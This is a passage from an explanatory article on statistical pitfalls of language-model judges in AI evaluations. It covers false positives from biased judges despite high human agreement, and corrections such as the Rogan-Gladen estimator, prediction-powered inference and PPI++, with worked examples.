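Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. To test it, Arawjo simulated studies in which the conditions being compared did not differ, so every significant result was a false positive. The simulated judges had biases modelled on documented ones, such as a preference for longer responses. The simulations varied the size of the bias, the judge's noise, the number of responses, the number of human labels and the type of score. One set of simulations covered 2,046 scenarios for each of nine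 common significance tests, with 200 simulated studies per scenario, or about 3.7 million tests in total.

Arawjo then compared the false-positive rate of tests on the raw judge scores, which should be 5%, with the judge's agreement with humans.

| Type of score | Agreement statistic | False-positive rate as agreement rises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa (squared distances), ICC(2,1) | Highest at about 0.80 to 0.90; back to 5% only above 0.99 |
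| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Pearson correlation | Rises throughout |
| Pass/fail | Cohen's kappa | Falls, but is still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81 |

A larger set of simulations, with up to 11 agreement statistics, gave similar results for numerical scores, although the peak moved. Percent agreement was no safer a guide. When bias was high, the same percent agreement could occur with almost no risk of a false positive or with near certainty of one. The false-positive rate stayed at 5% for judges without bias, whatever their agreement with humans, and for tests that used the human labels to correct the scores.

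It seems odd that a judge closer to humans should mislead more often. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of one point, the two models are equally good, and the judge gives one of them 0.2 points too much. The team has 200 responses per model. The only thing that varies below is the random noise in the judge's scores:

| Standard deviation of judge noise | Correlation with humans | False-positive rate |
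|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.45 | 15% |
| 1 point | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.5 points | 0.89 | 43% |
| None | 0.995 | 52% |

Reducing the noise raises the correlation, but it also shrinks the standard error, so the same 0.2-point bias becomes larger relative to that error. The bias barely affects the correlation. It does lower weighted kappa and the ICC, but only slightly, because both use squared differences. They approach 1 only when both noise and bias are tiny, which would explain why the risk in Arawjo's simulations eventually falls. With pass/fail scores, a judge can favour one model only by getting some verdicts wrong, and every wrong verdict counts as a disagreement, so the higher the kappa, the less biased the judge can be.

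The risky range of 0.80 to 0.90 depends on the biases and sample sizes in the simulations, so it does not apply to every judge. In the small calculation above, the risk is still over 50% at a correlation of 0.995, and 2,000 responses per model would make a false positive almost certain. In the comparison of C and D, the false-positive rate at a kappa of 0.90 ranged from 15% to nearly 100%, depending only on the number of responses. Converting a kappa into a false-positive risk therefore also requires knowing how many scores the study uses and how unevenly the judge errs. The simulations do show that no ordinary standard of "good agreement" keeps the risk at 5%.

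### A false finding from real essays

Arawjo also uses real grades to demonstrate the problem. The data are 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics: being busy (209 essays), distance learning (297), the impact of technology (176) and positive attitudes (178). Two trained raters had scored every essay for language proficiency from 1 to 5. Arawjo chose these topics because their average human scores were almost the same, between 3.06 and 3.15. A test on the raters' scores found no significant difference among the four topics (p = 0.47).

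The demonstration follows an imaginary researcher who wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic and can't grade 860 essays by hand. As precautions, the researcher has six language models from six providers grade every essay, averages their scores, and includes example grades from a separate set of essays in the prompts. The researcher also has two people grade 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic (Arawjo used the trained raters' existing scores for this). The weighted kappa between the two people's average and the judges' average is 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement.

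The researcher now runs standard tests on the judges' scores for all 860 essays. The test across the four topics gives p = 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly, even after adjustment for the six comparisons. For example, essays on distance learning score 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). The researcher reports these differences as a finding, and the kappa reassures the reviewers.

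The difference came mostly from the judges. They scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the trained raters did, and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. Averaging six judges couldn't remove biases they shared. When Arawjo used the 120 human grades to correct the judges' scores, the test across topics gave p = 0.31, and no pair of topics differed significantly.

One choice of 30 essays per topic could have been lucky, so Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices. The median kappa was 0.63, still "substantial". The uncorrected result was the same each time because it doesn't use the human grades. The corrected test across topics found a difference in 15 of the 300 repetitions (5.0%). In 11 of those 15 (3.7% of all repetitions), at least one pair of topics also differed significantly, which the researcher would need to report a finding. Tests on the human grades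 alone would have led to a false finding equally often, so the correction's advantage over them is greater precision.

The 300 repetitions all use the same essays and judge scores, so they show that the correction works reliably on this dataset, not that uncorrected judges mislead researchers 100% of the time. Arawjo picked topics with almost no true difference, and the judges were mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The example shows that a careful study can produce a false finding, but not how common such findings are. The same could happen when comparing AI models instead of topics.

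### What high agreement does establish

High agreement limits how wrong a comparison can be. If the judge and humans disagree on 3% of a model's responses, the judge's pass rate for that model can be off by at most 3 points, and by that much only if all the errors run in the same direction. The error in the gap between two models is therefore at most the sum of their disagreement rates, which is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 points for C and D. If the judge had put D 30 points ahead, humans would have put it ahead by at least 19.5 points, leaving sampling error aside. For a two-point lead, the disagreement rates would have to add up to less than 2% to guarantee that humans would put the same model ahead.

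Arawjo concludes that researchers should never rely on tests of uncorrected judge scores. That is slightly too strict when the gap is far beyond this limit, because researchers can then tell from the raw scores which model is better, though not by how much. But many comparisons of AI models are decided by a few points, and the limit is little help there.

The limit also requires a separate disagreement rate for each model, because one model may account for most of the disagreements in a validation sample that pools many models. In a sample divided equally among 16 models, an overall disagreement rate of 5% could in principle mean 80% on one model and none on the others.

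High agreement also means that most individual verdicts match a human's, at least on responses like those in the labelled subset. That agreement may not carry over to other material. Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar J on the two models' maths answers (0.64 and 0.67), but on biology its J was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other.

Finally, the more closely the judge's scores follow human grades, the more precision they can add to an estimate based on a small set of human labels. This is a good reason to want high agreement, but it applies only if the analyst uses those labels to correct for the judge's bias.

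### Current practice and official guidance

Few researchers correct their judge's scores. According to Fiedler, they commonly report raw scores with neither a correction nor a confidence interval. Arawjo cites 11 papers from AI, language-processing and human-computer interaction venues that ran significance tests directly on judge scores, and notes that researchers often justify this by citing high agreement. Arawjo asked some researchers who had done this for their data, but ethics restrictions prevented them from sharing it, so it is unclear whether their findings would hold after a correction. One reason corrections are rare is that the methods are little known. A full-text search of the ACM's digital library, a major collection of computing research, returned only ten results for "prediction-powered inference", the correction that Arawjo uses.

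Government bodies have begun to issue guidance, all of it voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft of its practices for automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and it covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results. NIST took public comments on the draft until the end of March.

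*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The document tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample, check the judges for bias, and log the judge's work as well as the model's. It lists agreement statistics and prediction-powered inference only as options that evaluators "may also consider".

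An evaluator could follow this guidance, validate the judge on a pooled sample, report a kappa of 0.90 and still publish the false gap between C and D, because the network does not ask for the judge's error rates on each model. The network also advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders throughout, saying this ensures that they compare outputs and not differences in grading. A fair comparison needs a common grader, but having one is not enough. The same judge graded C and D, and its grading errors produced the entire gap between them.

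The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, warns more directly about bias, saying that a judge that counts a model's refusals may misclassify them systematically and skew the results in one direction. It asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and version and how extensively humans audited its verdicts, and to give confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly gets an interval from 74% to 89%, which allows for the choice of questions. The institute doesn't mention that the interval would also need to allow for the judge's errors if a judge had graded the answers.

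The Canadian AI Safety Institute also says that human spot-checks can catch and correct a judge's systematic errors. Spot-checks can catch these errors, but replacing only the wrong verdicts that reviewers find changes the results very little. If humans regraded 200 of the 5,000 responses from each of C and D and their grades replaced the judge's, the false gap would shrink only from 4.5 points to about 4.3. Arawjo simulated this correction, and the results remained unreliable. To remove the bias, the team has to use the regraded responses to estimate how the judge errs on each model, then adjust the results for the responses no human has graded.

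## How can a pass rate be corrected from the judge's measured error rates?

The simplest correction comes from disease screening. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. In *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to calculate the share who are ill from the share who test positive and the test's error rates. Lee and colleagues apply this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to language-model judges.

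The estimator reverses the shrinkage rule from the running example. If p is the judge's expected pass rate and θ is again the share of responses that humans would pass, that rule is

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity).

The judge's scores supply p, and the labelled subset supplies the sensitivity and specificity. That leaves θ as the only unknown, and rearranging gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

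For model B in the running example, this is (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.30. For model A, it is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, so the corrected gap is the true 20 points instead of 12.

Counting responses shows why this works. If all 1,000 of B's responses were bad, the judge would pass 300 of them. It actually passes 480, which is 180 more. Replacing a bad response with a good one raises the chance of a pass by 0.60, from 0.30 to 0.90, so the extra 180 passes imply 180 / 0.60 = 300 good responses.

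### When the raw rate is too high or too low

The raw rate is too high when the judge wrongly passes more responses than it wrongly fails:

| Humans pass | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 1% | 36% |
| 30% (model B) | 21% | 3% | 48% |
| 50% (model A) | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 3% | 9% | 84% |

The two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate is θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]. For this judge, that is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, as in the running example. For a stricter judge, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, the errors would cancel at 25%, and the judge would understate the pass rate of every model whose true rate is higher.

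The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example passed only 24% of a model's responses, the corrected rate would be (0.24 − 0.30) / 0.60, or −10%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that no true rate could produce such a result with those error rates. The cause is either sampling error or error rates that don't apply to these responses. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar. GPT-5.4's specificity was 0.968, so the study corrected any raw rate below 3.2% to zero.

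A raw rate of zero is especially uninformative if the judge misses most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known fault patterns in conversations with transaction agents and reported no faults at all in one batch. The formula could not recover the true fault rate from that result. The paper also notes that the judge's sensitivity was measured on fault patterns, while its reported rate was measured on single turns of conversation. A valid correction needs both numbers for the same unit.

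### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds sampling error. Lee and colleagues use this formula for its variance (the square of the standard error), which Rogan and Gladen had already given:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of responses with only a judge score, m₀ is the number of labelled responses that humans failed, and m₁ is the number that they passed. Of B's 200 labelled responses, humans would typically pass 60 and fail 140. The terms inside the brackets are then:

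| Source of uncertainty | Calculation for model B | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000 | 0.00025 | 22% |
| Specificity | 0.70² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 140 | 0.00074 | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 0.30² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 60 | 0.00014 | 12% |

They add up to 0.00112. Dividing by J² (0.36) gives 0.0031. The square root of that is the standard error, 0.056, or 5.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%.

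Specificity contributes the most because 70% of B's responses are bad, and only bad responses can be wrongly passed. More judge scores would help little, because the standard error would still be 4.9 points even with an unlimited number.

The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of only 3.2 points, so in this example the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the labelled subset only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the human pass rate in that subset. Estimators that use both are more precise, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that their advantage is largest when J is small.

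### Why a weak judge makes the estimate unstable

Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage in the judge's scores, but it magnifies their errors as well. If the judge's pass rate is off by one point through bad luck, the corrected rate is off by 1.7 points when J is 0.60 and by 10 points when J is 0.10. With B's true pass rate and the same numbers of labels and judge scores, the standard error grows quickly as the judge gets worse:

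| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error before dividing by J | Standard error of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.6 points | 9.1 points |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.8 points | 19 points |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.9 points | 39 points |

In the last row, even the standard error formula is unreliable, because about one study in ten would estimate J to be negative. In those studies, the corrected rate would fall as the judge passed more responses.

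A good test can also give an uncertain result if the outcome is rare. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from measuring the specificity on only 32 people. A team using a judge to estimate how often a model does something rare and harmful would face the same problem.

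### The adjusted interval and its tests

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, performs poorly for this estimator. The interval can be far too narrow when there are few labels. If the judge passed all 60 of the good labelled responses, its estimated sensitivity would be 1 and the sensitivity term in the standard error would be zero, so the interval would omit the uncertainty about how often the judge fails good responses.

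Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjustment that Lang and Reiczigel devised for disease surveys. The analyst adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each of the two labelled groups, the good responses and the bad ones. The analyst also adds about two passes and two fails to the judge's other scores, then shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For model B, the adjusted interval is 18.7% to 41.1%, almost the same as before, but the adjustment makes more difference when there are fewer labels.

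To test the interval, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the one in the running example. They tried 21 true pass rates from 0% to 100% and generated 10,000 studies for each, every study with 1,000 judge scores and 200 labelled responses, half good and half bad. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every pass rate. The interval from the raw scores almost never did, except at a few pass rates. Since the simulated judge's error rates never changed, these results confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real judges have stable error rates.

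The second test used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and tried to recover six models' win rates among human voters. They set aside a random 10% of the pairs to measure the judge's error rates, corrected the win rates on the other 90%, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Coverage for the six models ranged from 95% to 99%, and the average interval width ranged from 17.8 to 26.7 percentage points. Such intervals are too wide for close comparisons, such as the one between the top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, which had true win rates of 85.0% and 78.6%.

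With so much uncertainty, the correction doesn't always improve a ranking. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the correct order:

| Judge | Pairs with human labels | Raw scores | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. The correction helped only when Lee and colleagues used more labels.

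The method also works for more than two grades. The analyst replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to responses of each true grade, then inverts that table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-grade review scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades. The true number of "weak accepts" was 250. The judge's raw count averaged 312, and the corrected count 265. Because the 200 labels were spread over six grades, the corrected counts varied about five times as much from run to run as the raw ones.

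### Which changes in the data does the correction survive?

Teams often label one set of responses and then use the judge on another, which may contain a different share of good responses. The correction still works when this share changes, because the change doesn't affect sensitivity, which is measured only on good responses, or specificity, which is measured only on bad ones.

Two other natural corrections give wrong estimates here. In the running example, 75% of the A responses that the judge passes are good, as are 12.5% of those it fails. Applying these percentages to B's verdicts would give an estimated pass rate of 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.125 = 42.5%. Subtracting the judge's average overstatement on A, 10 points, from B's 48% would give 38%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the true 30%. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, where humans passed 50% of the new responses but between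 25% and 75% of the labelled ones, the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased, while methods of the other two kinds did not.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates on the new responses differ from those on the labelled subset. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 on short responses and 0.50 on long ones, and the bad responses in the labelled subset are half short and half long, so the team measures a specificity of 0.70. If B's new responses are all long, the judge passes 62% of them. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 53%, but the true rate is 30%. Labelling more responses from the old mix would not reveal the problem.

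The two kinds of change often occur together. Harder tasks lower the share of good responses, but they may also produce subtler mistakes that the judge is more likely to miss. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against carrying over a single correction when error rates vary with features of the responses. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's pass rate, and then combining the results. This requires knowing which feature matters and having enough labels in each group, and it doesn't help with features nobody recorded.

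### Using one model's error rates for another

A comparison of two models raises the same issue, because the team must decide whether to measure the judge's error rates separately on each. Sharing one set of rates is tempting. The specificity in the numerator cancels when the team subtracts one corrected rate from the other, which leaves

corrected gap = raw gap / J.

In the running example, pooling the 400 labels from A and B gives the corrected gap a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 4.8 using human labels alone and 7.7 using separate error rates for each model. Sharing error rates also reduces the labeling needed, since a team could label only one model's responses and reuse the rates for every later model.

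But dividing by J can't change the sign of the gap. If differential error has put the wrong model ahead, correcting with shared rates will exaggerate its lead. In the earlier comparison of two equally good models, the judge wrongly put D 4.5 points ahead of C, and correcting both with C's error rates would increase the lead to 4.8 points. The standard error grows with the gap, so the false lead remains about as significant as before. If D were corrected with its own error rates, its pass rate would be (0.545 + 0.88 − 1) / 0.85 = 50%, and the lead would disappear.

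Small differences in the judge's error rates between two versions of a system can reverse a small gain. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version passes 65% of tasks, two points more than the old one, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's responses. The pass rate measured by the judge then falls by 0.25 points. These figures imply a J of 0.85, so applying the same correction to both versions would give a loss of about 0.3 points.

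Fiedler derives the general error that borrowed rates cause in a model's corrected pass rate:

error = [θ × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

A weak judge therefore enlarges any mismatch. In Fiedler's simulations, two models truly differed by five points, and the judge's J was 0.30 on the first. When its J was 0.60 on the second, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw scores.

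Even without a mismatch, correcting may not be worthwhile when two versions are nearly equal. At a J of 0.60, a true gap of two points shrinks to 1.2 in the raw scores, so correcting would recover only 0.8 points. Li notes that applying an old version's error rates to a new one can then do more harm than good, because dividing by J also enlarges the noise in the rates.

### Checking J and its difference between models

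Fiedler proposes checking that J is large enough on each model and that the difference in J between the models is close to zero, allowing for its uncertainty, before trusting a correction. Fiedler tried these checks in the earlier comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. To measure the judges' error rates, Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions (about 430 in maths and 240 in biology).

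The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected results. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
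| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 1.2 | 9.3 | 20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) |

In all five cases, shared error rates gave an estimate further from the true lead than the raw scores did, and an interval that excluded the true lead. Separate error rates gave intervals that contained it, but in biology these were too wide to be useful.

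Correcting Gemma's biology score with error rates measured on Qwen made it far less accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma's raw score was 69.9%, about seven points below the true 76.6%, while its corrected score was 24.4%. The problem was clear from Fiedler's checks, since J was close to zero on Gemma and the interval for the difference in J (−0.46 to −0.13) excluded zero.

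In maths and engineering, however, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Fiedler says that such an interval is necessary for sharing error rates but doesn't prove that sharing is safe. One reason is that J adds sensitivity and specificity together, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on one model, and a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 on another, has a J of 0.60 on both. Yet using the first model's rates to correct the second model's pass rate would make it 33 points too low.

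A stricter check is to compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately between the graded models. In Fiedler's measurements, Mistral Large's specificity on engineering questions was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, and its sensitivity on maths questions was 0.89 and 0.95 respectively. The intervals for both differences excluded zero. But when Gemma 4 31B judged maths answers, the intervals for the differences in sensitivity and specificity both included zero, and the shared correction still gave a false lead.

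These results come from two small models and an unusual grading task. The answer key also counts lucky guesses as correct, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been fair criticism of bad reasoning. Still, the results show that a team needs labels from both models to find out whether labels from one would have been enough.

Using separate error rates for each condition removes the bias from differential error but needs many labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compared how often models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different follow-up prompts. According to an automatic scorer, the rate of such claims was 11.3 points higher when the prompt insisted that the thing existed than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. A second language model, used as the reference in place of humans, found a difference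 of 7.0 points on the same cases. Correcting each condition with its own error rates, measured on 48 responses per condition, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

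## How can a small set of human labels correct a large set of judge scores?

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead uses them to measure the gap between the judge's average and the human average on the labeled responses, then subtracts that gap from the judge's average on the other responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed PPI for scientists who have machine predictions for many cases and careful measurements for a few (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). In an AI evaluation, the judge's scores are the predictions and the human labels are the measurements.

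For model B in the running example, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the judge's scores on the responses that no human has graded. The judge passes 480 of 1,000, or 0.48.
2. On the labelled subset, subtract the judge's score from the human label for each response, and average the differences. Humans typically pass 60 of the 200 responses and the judge passes 96, so the average difference is (60 − 96) / 200 = −0.18.
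3. Add the two results: 0.48 − 0.18 = 0.30, the true pass rate.
4. Add the variances of the two averages, which come from separate sets of responses, and take the square root.

In the fourth step, the judge's pass rate has a variance of 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000 = 0.00025. The human-minus-judge difference is −1 for the 21% of responses that the judge wrongly passes, +1 for the 3% that it wrongly fails, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is therefore 0.24 − 0.18² = 0.208, or 0.00104 after dividing by 200. The two variances add up to 0.00129, so the standard error is 3.6 points and the 95% interval runs from 23% to 37%.

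### Why a poor judge does not bias the result

If the judge's expected pass rate is p and the true rate is θ, the first average has an expected value of p and the second has an expected value of θ − p, so their sum has an expected value of θ for any p. If the judge passed every response, the first average would be 1 and the second would be the human pass rate in the labelled subset minus 1, so the estimate would equal that human pass rate. If the judge tossed a coin for each response, B's estimate would still centre on 30%, but its standard error would rise to 5.0 points, compared with 3.2 points using the 200 human labels alone.

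For p to cancel, the labelled responses must be a random sample of the responses under study. The team must also finalize the judge before using the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a tutorial, states that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the analysis. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the 200 labels, the difference measured on those responses will understate the difference on the other 1,000. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as tuning, such as changing a line of the prompt after looking at a few disagreements, and advises teams to set aside separate labelled responses for that work.

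This calculation is older than its current name, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. They use it when they have a rough measurement for everyone and an exact one for a sample.

### The weight in PPI++

For model B, PPI gives a larger standard error (3.6 points) than the human labels alone (3.2). The judge disagrees with humans so often that the differences between their scores vary almost as much as the human labels do (a variance of 0.208 compared with 0.210). Averaging the differences instead of the labels therefore barely reduces the error, and PPI adds the sampling error in the judge's pass rate.

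Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled subset + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other responses − judge's pass rate on the labelled subset)

Setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI estimate. Because the judge grades two random samples from the same pool, the expression in brackets has an expected value of zero, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate.

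The bracket shows whether the labelled subset happened to contain unusually good responses. Suppose humans pass 31.5% of B's labelled responses, and the judge passes 51% of them but only 48% of the rest. The labelled responses were probably a little better than average, so the estimate for B should be below 31.5%. The original PPI subtracts the full three points and gives 28.5%, which is too low. A weight of 0.42 subtracts 1.3 points and gives 30.2%.

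The best weight is the one that minimises the variance. Let V_H be the variance of the human labels, V_J the variance of the judge's scores and C their covariance, with m labelled responses and n others. The variance of the estimate is

V_H/m − 2λC/m + λ² × V_J × (1/m + 1/n).

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = (C / V_J) × n / (n + m).

For pass/fail grades, C = J × θ(1 − θ), where J is Youden's J. For model B, C is 0.60 × 0.21 = 0.126 and V_J is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.250, so C / V_J is 0.505. Multiplying that ratio by 1,000 / 1,200 gives λ = 0.42.

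Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that C / V_J is the slope of a regression of human labels on judge scores. Humans pass about 56% of the responses that the judge passes and 6% of those it fails, so each extra judge pass predicts about half an extra human pass. The second factor lowers the weight because the judge's pass rate on the other responses is also an estimate. This factor approaches 1 as the team collects more judge scores.

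### Four estimators on the running example

These are the standard errors, in percentage points, with 200 labelled responses and 1,000 others for each model:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| PPI | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 5.2 | 5.6 | 7.7 |

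All four methods give estimates centred on the true pass rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator does not use the human pass rate in the labelled subset, and it divides by J. PPI uses the human pass rate but gives the judge full weight even when its verdicts are only loosely related to the humans'. PPI++ also uses the human pass rate, but adjusts it only as far as the judge's past agreement with the humans justifies.

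*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives general variance formulas, which give the same standard errors for model B. It proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equally precise. For pass/fail grades, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be without further assumptions.

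The paper tested this ordering in simulations of 2,000 responses each, with judge sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8 and human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. All the corrected intervals had coverage close to the intended 90%. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the original PPI intervals. This gain was bigger than in the running example because most of the simulated judges were worse. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

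The second test used human votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 faced three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pairing, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Their J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled subset, estimated the win rate among all voters, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, in points |
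|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | From 0% to almost 100% | (not comparable) |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |

PPI++ was the best of the corrections, but the standard formula for a proportion, applied to those 41 to 49 human votes alone, gives an interval only 23 to 26 points wide. Judges this weak therefore added no visible precision, and although the correction made their scores safe to use, the team could have left them out.

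### Differences between models

The simplest way to compare two models is to correct each model's pass rate with human labels of its own responses, then subtract one rate from the other. In the running example, the estimated gap centres on 20 points with a margin of 7.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the human labels alone. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates had a standard error of 3.9 points, slightly lower than the 4.1 of PPI++, but it assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models.

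PPI++ doesn't need this assumption, so it removes the false lead that an excellent judge gave model D over the equally good model C, and the corrected gap centres on zero. Because that judge agrees closely with humans on both models, the standard error falls from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 2.9 with PPI++.

If both models answer the same tasks, the team can apply PPI to the difference between their scores on each task, calculated once from human grades and once from the judge's. Because a task's difficulty affects both models, it largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Arawjo notes that this requires people to grade both models' responses to every labelled task.

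The shared Rogan-Gladen correction did badly in Fiedler's simulations, but the coverage of PPI++ stayed close to 95% at every J, and its estimates remained comparatively stable as the difference in J between the two models grew. The simulations suited PPI++ because the labelled responses were random samples. PPI++ also generally needs new human labels for each model a team adds, and avoiding this is the main attraction of shared error rates.

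### Scores on a scale

PPI works the same way for scores from 1 to 10. If the judge's average on the unlabelled responses is 7.4, and humans score the labelled responses 0.9 points lower than the judge on average, the corrected mean is 6.5. The best weight also adjusts for differences in scale, so it can be above 1 if the judge uses a narrower range of scores than people do. Eyre and Madras therefore leave it unrestricted in their tests, though they note that limiting it to between 0 and 1 may improve the results on some data.

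A single weight assumes that each extra point from the judge corresponds to the same average increase in the human score. That is always true for pass/fail grades, which have only two values, but on a longer scale a judge's 9 and 10 may be almost interchangeable while its 4 and 5 mark a real difference in quality. A more flexible version uses the labelled subset to estimate the average human score for each judge score, then applies PPI to those estimates instead of the raw judge scores.

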